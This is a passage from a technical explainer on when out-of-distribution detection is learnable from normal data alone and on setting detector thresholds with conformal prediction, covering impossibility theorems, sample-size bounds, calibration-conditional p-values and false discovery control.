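*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when an algorithm can find a good detector from normal data alone. It extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS.

In their framework, the builder specifies which pairs of P and Q might occur and which detectors the algorithm may return. The algorithm receives n normal training examples and returns one of those detectors. With a single normal class and equal costs for the two errors, its risk is

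(1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × miss rate,

where p is again the share of OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk comes within ε(n) of the lowest risk among the allowed detectors, with ε(n) shrinking to zero as n grows. The same algorithm and the same ε(n) have to work for every possible pair and every p.

Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition, which they call the linear condition. For every pair and every p,

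lowest risk = (1 − p) × lowest false-alarm rate + p × lowest miss rate,

where a different detector may achieve each of the three minimums. The reason is that normal training examples contain no information about p. The algorithm therefore has to return a detector that is close to the best when only false alarms count and also close to the best when only misses count. If only one pair is possible, the condition is sufficient as well.

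The condition fails whenever P and Q overlap, if the allowed detectors include one that accepts everything and one that flags everything. With these two detectors, the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate are both zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But at p = 1/2 the left-hand side is at least (1 − TV)/2, which is positive when P and Q overlap. Fang and colleagues show that if every pair of distributions is possible, OOD detection is unlearnable for any set of detectors that do not all make the same decisions.

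This impossibility result gives no reason to expect many errors when the distributions are well separated. Two Gaussians overlap everywhere, however far apart they are, but at δ = 11 the overlap is so slight (1 − TV is about 4 × 10⁻⁸) that a builder who knew both distributions could avoid nearly all errors. The problem still counts as unlearnable because the best threshold depends on p, which the algorithm doesn't know.

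The results for AUROC are harder to dismiss, since AUROC does not depend on p. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and OOD inputs are spread evenly over either its left half or its right half. A score that ranks everything on the left as more unusual than everything on the right gets an AUROC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. For any score, the two AUROCs average 0.5, because an equal mixture of the two OOD distributions matches the normal one. The algorithm cannot determine from normal data which case it faces. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for OOD distributions that overlap different parts of the normal one.

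### Limited detectors and favourable cases

Even when normal and OOD inputs don't overlap, detection is not learnable if the set of allowed detectors is too limited. For example, suppose each detector accepts the inside of one circle, normal inputs lie on a ring, and all OOD inputs lie at the ring's centre. One circle can accept every normal input and another can reject every OOD input, so either error can be zero separately. But a circle that excludes the centre contains less than half of the ring, so no single detector keeps both errors low.

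Fang and colleagues formalise this difficulty in a theorem that uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the allowed detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary learning with examples of both classes, but it rules out learnability in OOD detection with disjoint supports under two conditions. Every point must be flagged by at least one allowed detector, and there must be no limit on how many points a detector can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension. The theorem does not apply to a nearest-neighbour detector, because its accepted region can become more complicated with every training vector it stores.

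They also identify conditions that make OOD detection learnable.

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** With one normal class and disjoint supports, the allowed detectors have to include practically every way of dividing the inputs. The algorithm can then accept exactly the inputs it has already seen. Digital images do take finitely many values, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so memorising them is hopeless.
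- **Finitely many possible normal distributions.** If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each normal distribution on the list, one allowed detector is close to the best against every OOD distribution that could accompany it.
- **Bounded densities.** Normal and OOD inputs, mixed half and half, fill a known region of finite size, and their joint density there stays between 1/b and b for some constant b. If the allowed detectors have limited complexity and always include a perfect one, detection is learnable.

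The last condition is easiest to understand when the region is one of ordinary volume. Normal inputs then have no sparse areas that the training set could miss, and OOD inputs cannot concentrate in a small space. An algorithm can look for the smallest allowed region that contains its training data, because any small volume it accepts by mistake can contain only a small share of OOD inputs. This approach requires the builder to make a strong assumption about inputs that nobody has seen.

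### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Requiring the same ε(n) for all distributions is demanding. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker notion, non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm determines when to stop drawing examples and the number may depend on the distribution. They also let the algorithm return any detector, so failure cannot result from a limited set of detectors.

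Even then, disjoint supports are not enough, because every algorithm has an expected risk of at least p(1 − p) on some pair of distributions with disjoint supports.

1. Suppose the algorithm's expected risk is at most r on every pair. Give it normal inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It stops after a finite number of examples.
2. Pick any point y in the interval. Remove a tiny gap around y from the normal distribution, move the lost probability somewhere else, and put all OOD inputs at y. If the gap is small enough, the training examples almost never reveal it, so the algorithm behaves as before.
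3. If the algorithm accepts y with probability q, its risk on this new pair is at least about p × q. So q is at most about r/p, for every y.
4. Go back to the distribution without a gap. On average the algorithm accepts at most a share r/p of the interval, so its risk is at least (1 − p)(1 − r/p). This can't exceed r, and solving for r gives r ≥ p(1 − p).

When 1% of inputs are OOD, the bound is 0.99%. A system with no detector accepts every input and has a risk of 1%. So when OOD inputs are rare, disjoint supports alone guarantee practically no improvement over having no detector.

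The same construction disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. As Garov and Chaudhuri state it, the conjecture is that OOD detection is learnable if the allowed detectors have finite VC dimension and, for every pair, include one that is close to the best on both errors. In a slightly simplified version of the counterexample, each allowed detector accepts the whole line except one point. The VC dimension is 1, and if all OOD inputs are at y, the detector that excludes y is perfect. But the algorithm cannot find y from the training data.

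### Regions that normal data can identify

The counterexample leaves open which families of regions an algorithm can learn from examples inside the region alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this as the problem of learning from positive examples only, where the true normal region belongs to a known family and OOD inputs may fall anywhere outside it.

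A natural algorithm is the closure rule, which accepts an input only if it lies in every region of the family that contains all the training data. The true region is one of these, so the rule never accepts an OOD input. Whether its false alarms vanish depends on the family. By a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues credit to Gereb-Graus, uniform learning is possible exactly when the set of all finite intersections of the family's regions has finite VC dimension.

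For example, if the family consists of boxes with sides parallel to the axes, the closure is the smallest box around the training data. A new normal input falls outside this box only if it has the largest or smallest value of some feature among all n + 1 inputs. With m features, the probability of this is at most 2m/(n + 1), or about 2% for 512 features and 50,000 training vectors. If the family consists of half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, learning from normal examples alone is impossible in two or more dimensions, because intersections of half-spaces can have any number of sides. Half-spaces are among the easiest regions to learn when examples of both classes are available.

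Ben-David and colleagues' own theorem covers algorithms that must return a member of the family, which the closure often isn't. Besides finite VC dimension, such an algorithm needs a list of regions that each contain all the training data, with any given point outside the closure falling in only a small fraction of them. The length of the list may depend on that fraction but not on the training data. The algorithm picks a region from the list at random, so it is unlikely to accept any particular OOD input. Ben-David and colleagues also give a family with VC dimension 1 that no such algorithm can learn, even non-uniformly.

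### What each assumption buys

Garov and Chaudhuri work through several assumptions that a builder might add to disjoint supports.

| Assumption | Learnable if the algorithm chooses when to stop? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| OOD inputs more than τ from all normal inputs | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
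| Disjoint supports and a smooth density for normal or OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a convex normal region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with a density for normal inputs | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Smooth here means Hölder continuous, so the density changes by at most C × d^γ between points a distance d apart, where the builder knows the constants C and γ. If the OOD density is smooth, it must be zero at every normal input and can only rise gradually from there. A detector that accepts only small neighbourhoods of the training vectors therefore accepts few OOD inputs, even though some may lie arbitrarily close to normal ones. This is one of the few positive results for near-OOD inputs, which Fang and colleagues call an open question.

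If the normal region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the smallest convex region around the training data lies inside it, so accepting that smaller region causes no misses. But the false alarm rate can still be high. If nearly all normal inputs lie on the circumference of a disc, the training points form the corners of a polygon that excludes almost all of the circumference. Requiring the normal inputs to have a probability density rules this out, because the circumference has no area and so would have zero probability. Convexity is also a doubtful assumption for a classifier's features, because different classes usually form separate clusters.

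### A nearest-neighbour threshold with a proof

Of these assumptions, a gap between normal and OOD inputs best fits a distance threshold. Suppose that every OOD input lies more than τ from every normal input, in whichever space the detector measures distance. The nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold τ accepts an input exactly when it lies within τ of at least one training vector.

The detector never accepts an OOD input. Each stored vector is a normal input, so by assumption no OOD input lies within τ of it. This holds for any OOD distribution and any number of training vectors. It also holds against an adversary who knows the training set, as long as none of the adversary's inputs lies within τ of a normal input. A lower threshold would also prevent all misses but cause more false alarms, so τ is the best threshold with this guarantee.

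The assumption implies almost directly that the detector misses no novel inputs. The harder part of the theorem is showing that false alarms disappear as the training set grows. A false alarm occurs when a normal input has no training vector within τ, which becomes rare once training vectors cover nearly all of the normal region. Calibration on held-out normal data, the subject of the next section, bounds only false alarms, not misses.

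If the normal region could be arbitrarily large, no sample size fixed in advance would be enough. For a sample of size N, the inputs could lie at 3N points on a line, spaced 2τ apart, with normal inputs at 2N of them and OOD inputs at the other N. An algorithm given N training examples sees at most half of the normal points and cannot distinguish the rest from the OOD points. Garov and Chaudhuri use this example to show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of p and (1 − p)/2.

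A builder who can keep collecting data avoids this problem. False alarms are visible, so the builder can add training vectors until nearly all fresh normal inputs fall within τ of a stored one. Sun and colleagues' detector also avoids the problem, because its feature vectors all lie on a sphere of radius 1. According to Fang and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour detector's risk converges to the best possible if there is a gap, the inputs form a closed, bounded set, and the classes of normal inputs are learnable.

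### How many training vectors it takes

Garov and Chaudhuri use a grid to bound the sample size. They assume the normal region fits inside a cube in m dimensions, where m is the number of features, and divide the cube into cells whose longest diagonal is τ, so each side is τ/√m. If a cell contains a training vector, the detector accepts the whole cell, because no two points in it are more than τ apart. False alarms can therefore occur only in cells that contain no training vectors.

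Let M be the number of cells and w the probability that a normal input falls in a particular cell. The chance that n training vectors all miss this cell and a new normal input then lands in it is w(1 − w)ⁿ. This is at most w × exp(−nw), which is largest at w = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up over all cells shows that

expected false-alarm rate ≤ M/(en).

To get the expected rate down to 5%, it is enough to have n = M/(0.05e), or about 7.4 training vectors per cell.

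Suppose τ is a tenth of the cube's diagonal. Each side of the cube then has ten cells, so M = 10ᵐ.

| Features | Cells | Training vectors that suffice | Training vectors needed if normal inputs fill the cube evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 736 | at least 16 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | at least 37,000 |
| 512 | 10⁵¹² | 7.4 × 10⁵¹² | at least 10¹⁹⁸ |

The middle column is an upper bound that can be far higher than necessary, so the last column gives a lower bound computed from volumes. For evenly spread data, the true requirement lies between the two. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius τ covers at most 0.00255% of the cube, so covering 95% of the cube takes at least 37,000 balls. With 512 features, even the lower bound is too large to meet in practice.

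These figures concern the average over possible training sets, whereas Garov and Chaudhuri's own argument gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. A cell with probability at least ε/M remains empty with probability at most exp(−εn/M), so n = (M/ε) × ln(M/δ) training vectors keep the false-alarm rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ε and δ both at 5%, the guarantee requires about 15,000 vectors for 2 features and 5 × 10¹² for 10.

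M only has to count the cells that normal inputs can reach, and real feature vectors do not fill a cube. The proof also works for any division of the normal region into pieces no wider than τ, not just a grid. With 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees an expected false-alarm rate of at most 5% if about 6,800 such pieces cover the normal region. That many pieces could be enough if the features lie close to a low-dimensional surface and τ is large compared with the variation within a class. The builder can measure the false-alarm rate directly on held-out normal data, without knowing how many pieces are needed.

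### Whether real data satisfy the assumptions

No such check exists for τ. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the builder knows it in advance, and normal data provide no information about it. Examples of OOD inputs can show that a proposed τ is too large, but not that it is small enough, because the next novel input may lie closer to the normal data. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the lowest OOD score was 0.7, so τ must be below 0.7, but we don't know how far below. A threshold just under 0.7 already flags 25% of the normal inputs.

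Garov and Chaudhuri present their positive results as a response to earlier, more pessimistic theorems. They suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because real and benchmark data have favourable properties. They write that inputs with different labels or styles are generally separated, as are the features of a suitably trained network, and they give ImageNet and the OOD set ImageNet-O as an example. They do not measure the gap. Any two finite sets of images with none in common are some distance apart, so a gap in a benchmark means little unless it is wide compared with the spacing between normal inputs.

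Benchmark scores suggest that detectors often don't fully separate novel inputs from familiar ones. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a detector trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.972 against photographs of house numbers and 0.918 against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD dataset. Perfect separation would give an AUROC of 1. If the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is apart from small irregularities, an AUROC of 0.918 means that the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 16.4% at any threshold. A threshold with 5% false alarms would therefore miss at least 11.4% of the CIFAR-100 images. This detector does not measure distance, and a better score might separate the same images.

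If a nearest-neighbour detector accepts an OOD input at some threshold, that input lies within the threshold distance of a normal one, so τ must be smaller than that threshold. A single miss at the usual 95% threshold therefore proves that this threshold is too high for the theorem to apply.

The gap assumption is therefore plausible for far-OOD inputs in good features and doubtful for near-OOD inputs, where a guarantee would be most useful. Garov and Chaudhuri concede that their results generally fall short of explaining the practical success of detectors. They suspect this is partly because the theory is worst-case. In the theorems, unlike in benchmarks, an adversary can choose the distributions after seeing the algorithm and, for instance, place all OOD inputs in a gap too small to detect from the training data.

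An average-case theory would have to assign a probability to each OOD distribution that might occur. The average miss rate is then the miss rate under the mixture of these distributions, so assigning the probabilities amounts to assuming a single Q. The total variation bound applies to that Q, and the best detector is the density ratio described in the first section. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, assumes that OOD inputs are uniform in feature space. A guarantee based on such an assumption can be mathematically exact and still fail on the novel inputs the detector encounters.

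Garov and Chaudhuri also propose giving the detector a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. This changes the problem, since the batch contains information about Q. If S is the distribution of everything that arrives and the builder knows p, then

Q = [S − (1 − p)P]/p.

The builder can estimate S from the batch and P from the training data, without any labelled OOD inputs. But dividing by p magnifies errors in those estimates, by a factor of 100 when 1% of inputs are OOD.

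## Setting the threshold from held-out normal data

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from the scores of a calibration set. It bounds only false alarms, but it requires no model of the normal data and no assumptions about OOD inputs.

### The procedure

1. Train the network and fix everything that goes into the score, such as the layer, the class means, the covariance matrix or the number of neighbours.
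2. Compute the scores of n calibration inputs, which are normal inputs that played no part in step 1.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate α, multiply it by n + 1 and round down. Call the result ℓ.
4. Use the ℓ-th largest calibration score as the threshold, and flag a new input if its score is higher.

With 999 calibration inputs and a rate of 5%, ℓ = 0.05 × (999 + 1) = 50. The threshold is the 50th largest calibration score, which is the 950th smallest.

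Suppose the new input is normal, and add its score to the 999 others. If all 1,000 inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags the input exactly when its score is among the 50 largest, which has probability 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

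The proof assumes only that the 1,000 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if we reorder them. They don't have to be fully independent. Exchangeability fails when normal data change after calibration, which the next section covers.

The score can be any function fixed before calibration. The chi-squared threshold for 512 features gave 20% false alarms instead of 5% when the true variances were 5% larger than the model's. A calibrated threshold avoids this problem because the calibration scores are too large by the same factor as the scores of new normal inputs.

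The number of calibration inputs, n, limits how low the rate α can be. The threshold has to be one of the calibration scores, so ℓ must be at least 1 and α at least 1/(n + 1). A 5% rate needs at least 19 calibration inputs, and a rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. With fewer inputs than the rate requires, the procedure flags nothing.

### Why the training data cannot serve

Because the score was built from the training inputs, they are not exchangeable with new ones. With the nearest-neighbour score at k = 1, for example, every training vector is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold set on the training data would be zero and the detector would flag practically every new input. The Mahalanobis distance has a milder form of the same problem, as the earlier example with 5,000 training vectors showed.

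Anything the builder estimates from the calibration set causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Contrastive Conformal Sets* (2026) avoids it for a Mahalanobis detector by estimating the covariance from one half of the calibration data and the threshold from the other. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) also uses conformal scores during training, and recalibrates once the model is fixed because a threshold computed while the network is still changing has no guarantee. Comparing several layers on the calibration set and keeping the one with the most convenient threshold would also invalidate the proof.

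### Conformal p-values

The conformal p-value expresses the same rule as a number for each input:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

Flagging inputs with a p-value of at most α is the same as using the threshold above. For every t between 0 and 1, a normal input has a p-value of at most t with probability at most t. The p-value is not the probability that the input is normal, because that probability depends on how common OOD inputs are and what they look like.

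For example, suppose the calibration set is the twenty normal scores of the two-dimensional detector in the first section. The five largest are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.8. A new input with a score of 1.0 has a p-value of 4/21, or about 0.19, and one with a score of 5.0 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold has to be 1.8. The threshold of 1.5 used earlier accepts 95% of these twenty scores, but it only guarantees a rate of at most 2/21, or about 9.5%, the same as a threshold at the next calibration score down, 1.3. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.8 makes the detector miss the OOD input at 1.6, so it misses three of the five OOD inputs instead of two.

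### The rate for the calibration set in hand

The 5% guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues explain it by imagining many researchers who each collect one calibration set. Their false-alarm rates average 5%, but the largest scores in one researcher's set may happen to be unusually small. That researcher's threshold is then too low for every future input.

If scores are continuous, the realised false-alarm rate at the ℓ-th largest of n calibration scores exactly follows the Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. For each calibration input, some share of all normal inputs has a higher score. These n shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the realised rate is the ℓ-th smallest of them. Bates and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Vladimir Vovk.

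With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the realised rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. It exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration sets and 6% for about 8%. The table below gives the probabilities for three cases that Bates and colleagues discuss.

| Calibration inputs | Target rate | Realised rate exceeds | Share of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15% | 5.5% |
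| 1,600 | 10% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 1,600 | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |

The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so precision depends on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold. With 1,600 inputs, about 160 scores lie above it at a target of 10%, but only about 16 at a target of 1%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested the law on real images. They divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on all the other photographs. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 measured rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones. With 10,000 calibration images, the predicted standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is only 0.3 percentage points.

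A builder who wants assurance about a particular calibration set can use a higher threshold. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, search for the largest ℓ for which the realised rate, under the Beta distribution, is at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The table shows the result for α = 5% and δ = 10%.

| Calibration inputs | Threshold for 5% on average | Threshold for at most 5% with 90% confidence | Average rate at the second threshold |
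|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th largest score | 2nd largest | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th largest | 41st largest | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 500th largest | 472nd largest | 4.7% |

With 10,000 calibration inputs, the stronger guarantee raises the threshold only slightly. With 100, it raises the threshold enough to more than halve the average false-alarm rate, but this also lets more OOD inputs through. The minimum number of calibration inputs rises from 19 to 45 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and from 9,999 to about 23,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

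### One correction for every threshold

This choice of ℓ gives a guarantee for only one rate, picked in advance. Bates and colleagues construct p-values, which they call calibration-conditional, that are valid at all rates at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the share of normal inputs with an adjusted p-value of at most t is at most t, for every t.

The construction uses the same n uniform random numbers as the Beta result. Suppose we can find limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest number is below b₁, the second smallest is below b₂, and so on for all n. Then bᵢ is an upper limit on the realised false-alarm rate at the i-th largest calibration score, so replacing each ordinary p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ gives the guarantee.

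There are many possible sets of limits. A standard one, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, adds the same amount to every p-value. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, that amount is about 0.039, so no input could ever be flagged at a 1% rate. Detection depends on small p-values, so Bates and colleagues want limits that are tight for small i and can be loose elsewhere. They obtain these from a generalisation of an inequality by Simes:

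bᵢ = 1 − δ^(1/r) × [ (n + 1 − i)(n − i)…(n + 2 − i − r) / (n(n − 1)…(n + 1 − r)) ]^(1/r), with r = n/2.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, this raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and raises a p-value of 25/1,001 (about 0.025) to 0.0377. To be flagged at 5%, an input now has to score above the 33rd largest calibration score. The threshold is the 41st largest score if the builder fixes the 5% rate in advance, and the 50th largest for the average guarantee.

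The Simes limits are too conservative at moderate rates even with unlimited data, since at a nominal 5% the average false-alarm rate levels off at no more than 3.75%. Bates and colleagues therefore combine the Simes limits with limits from large-sample theory, which are looser for the smallest p-values but tighter for larger ones, and take the lower of the two at each i. They then use simulation to adjust the large-sample curve until all n limits hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. They call this the Monte Carlo adjustment, and it takes a few seconds for 10,000 calibration inputs. The average false-alarm rate under this adjustment approaches the nominal 5% as the calibration set grows.

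The same limits give an upper bound on the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. For example, if 24 of 1,000 calibration scores are at or above a threshold, the Simes limits put its true false-alarm rate at no more than b₂₅, or 3.77%. The bounds for all thresholds hold simultaneously with 90% probability, so the builder can compare them before choosing a threshold. They still apply if the builder chooses the threshold using example OOD inputs, as long as the score function does not change.

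### Many inputs at once

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is 5%. In the first section's example with 1% OOD inputs, only 12.4% of the flags were correct. People who must follow up each flag may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. This share is counted as zero when nothing is flagged.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose α is 10% and the p-values of ten inputs begin 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.038 and 0.21, with the rest larger. The limits for the first five are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags four inputs. Whether it flags an input depends on the rest of the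 batch. If the other nine inputs had been ordinary, with p-values above 0.1, the limit for the input at 0.038 would have been 0.01, and the procedure would not have flagged it.

The original proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all use the same calibration set. If the largest scores in that set are unusually small, the p-values of all new inputs are too small together. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of positive dependence. If the normal inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration set, the rate is at most α times the share of normal inputs in the batch, which the builder does not need to know.

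This is again an average over calibration sets, and also over batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the actual share of flags that are wrong.

Flagging nothing also satisfies a limit on the false discovery rate, and with a small calibration set the procedure often does flag nothing. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the procedure can flag k inputs only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m. Suppose a batch has m = 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, with n = 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 10%. The procedure then has to flag at least 100 inputs or none, and it can flag exactly 100 only if they all score higher than every calibration input. If 70 of the OOD inputs score that high, along with the roughly ten normal inputs expected to by chance, the procedure usually flags nothing. With 10,000 calibration inputs, ten such scores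 would be enough.

*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives a case where improving the score cannot help. The batch and the calibration set each have 1,000 inputs, and α is again 10%, so at least ten inputs have to score above every calibration input. If the batch contains five OOD inputs and the score separates them perfectly, the detector catches only 3.1% of them on average, because five normal inputs would also have to score above every calibration input. The batch has about as many normal inputs as the calibration set, so each of the five highest normal scores comes from the batch with a probability of about one half, and the probability that all five do is about (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. With ten OOD inputs and the same score, the detector catches all of them.

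Scores with the same AUROC have been found to differ by tens of percentage points in the share of OOD inputs they catch. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, whereas this procedure uses only very low ones.

### What the stronger guarantee costs

Bates and colleagues measured what is lost by using calibration-conditional p-values on seven standard datasets. They scored points with an isolation forest, which rates a point as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest. Outliers made up one tenth of each test set, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. They repeated the experiment with many calibration sets, using the Monte Carlo adjustment with δ = 10%. The last two columns show the false discovery rate that one calibration set in ten exceeded.

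| Dataset | Outliers caught, ordinary p-values | Outliers caught, adjusted | Rate exceeded by one set in ten, ordinary | Same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| ALOI (object images) | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

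The adjustment removes almost no detections when outliers score far above the calibration set. For the digits, it removes more than three quarters of them, but it also prevents the 27% false discovery rate that an unlucky calibration set produces without it. Whether to accept that loss depends on how burdensome it is to follow up a wrong flag. On ALOI, the score is so poor that the choice of p-value makes no difference.

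### Testing a whole batch

Fisher's combination test can check whether a batch of m inputs contains any OOD inputs. It adds up −2 log(p-value) over the batch and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. This can reveal a weak signal spread over many inputs.

The test requires independent p-values, and Bates and colleagues prove that it fails with conformal ones. For two normal inputs, the correlation between their terms is only 1/(n + 2), but the sum contains about m² pairs. Its variance is therefore larger than the chi-squared distribution predicts, by a factor of about 1 + m/n. For large samples, a test with a nominal level of 5% raises a false alarm with probability

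1 − Φ(1.645 / √(1 + m/n)),

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian distribution function. If there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, this is 1 − Φ(0.82), or 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, it is at least 71.7%. More calibration data solves the problem only if the batch does not grow with it. For ten new inputs and 1,000 calibration inputs, the formula gives 5.1%.

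Bates and colleagues correct the test by adding 2m(√(1 + m/n) − 1) to Fisher's sum and dividing the result by √(1 + m/n) before the comparison. This restores the 5% level on average. Calibration-conditional p-values also work and give assurance for the specific calibration set being used, but they make the test very cautious for large batches.

### Several scores for one input

Different scores catch different OOD inputs, so a builder may want to combine several, but adding them can hide the signal. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent Gaussian scores. If OOD inputs raise one score by a standard deviation and lower the other by the same amount, the sum has the same distribution as for normal inputs, so a test with 5% false alarms catches only 5% of OOD inputs. Testing the scores separately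 catches at least 17%. The sum works better when OOD inputs raise both scores.

Their detector computes a conformal p-value for each of K scores, sorts them, and flags the input if, for some i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi / (K × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

This is a stricter form of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. Bates and colleagues prove positive dependence between p-values from different inputs. Here all the p-values come from the same input and can depend on each other in any way, so the rule includes the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which protects against every form of dependence. The factor 1 + ε allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. If the calibration set is large enough, the realised false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

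The protection makes the test less sensitive to a single unusual score. With eleven scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, such a score leads to a flag only if its p-value is at most 0.15%. A simpler rule would flag an input if any p-value is at most α/K, here 0.9%, which also keeps the average false-alarm rate below α under any dependence. For the rule of Magesh and colleagues to flag an input that the simpler rule accepts, at least four of the eleven scores must be unusual together, even with ε = 0. This may be common, since their scores come from neighbouring layers of one network.

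One detector, with CIFAR-10 as normal data, combined Mahalanobis distances from five layers, five scores based on correlations between features, and one score based on the classifier's outputs. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it detected between 97.0% and 98.0% of the images in each of four OOD datasets, compared with between 82.8% and 91.0% for the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer alone. The distances from the second, third and fifth layers were useful for detecting three of the OOD datasets but not the images of house numbers, for which the fourth layer was better.

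The experiments do not quite meet the conditions of the theorem. For eleven scores with α = 10%, ε = 1 and 90% confidence, the theorem requires about 10,600 calibration images, and Magesh and colleagues used 5,000. A larger ε would require fewer images but would lower the cutoffs further. The 5,000 images also came from the classifier's training dataset. Magesh and colleagues did not use them to estimate the means and covariances, but if the network had trained on them, as pre-trained networks usually have, the feature map was not independent of them. The false-alarm rates on test data still stayed below the bound in every setting they tried.

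### Corrected benchmark results

Benchmarks also estimate false-alarm rates from a finite sample of normal images. Novello and colleagues propose replacing the measured rate at each threshold with the upper bound of Bates and colleagues and computing the AUROC from the corrected curve. They did this for 18 detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark, using the Monte Carlo adjustment with δ = 1%. The table shows two of these detectors, the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues.

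| Normal data | OOD data | Nearest neighbours: AUROC, corrected | Mahalanobis: AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.907, 0.897 | 0.867, 0.855 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.931, 0.922 | 0.902, 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803, 0.788 | 0.588, 0.569 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.823, 0.809 | 0.701, 0.683 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.818, 0.803 | 0.625, 0.607 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.935, 0.923 | 0.749, 0.731 |

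Most corrections are between 0.01 and 0.02. Novello and colleagues point out that new detectors often beat the previous best by less than this. However, all detectors are tested on the same normal images, so their corrections are nearly the same and hardly change their order. The two best detectors for near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100 were 0.0006 apart before the correction and 0.0007 apart after it. The corrections were larger and varied more on ADBench, whose anomaly-detection datasets are mostly much smaller.

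The corrected AUROC is conservative only in its false-alarm rate. The share of OOD images caught is still measured on the benchmark's own OOD datasets, and the correction does not account for novel inputs that are harder to detect than those.

### Detectors with calibration built in

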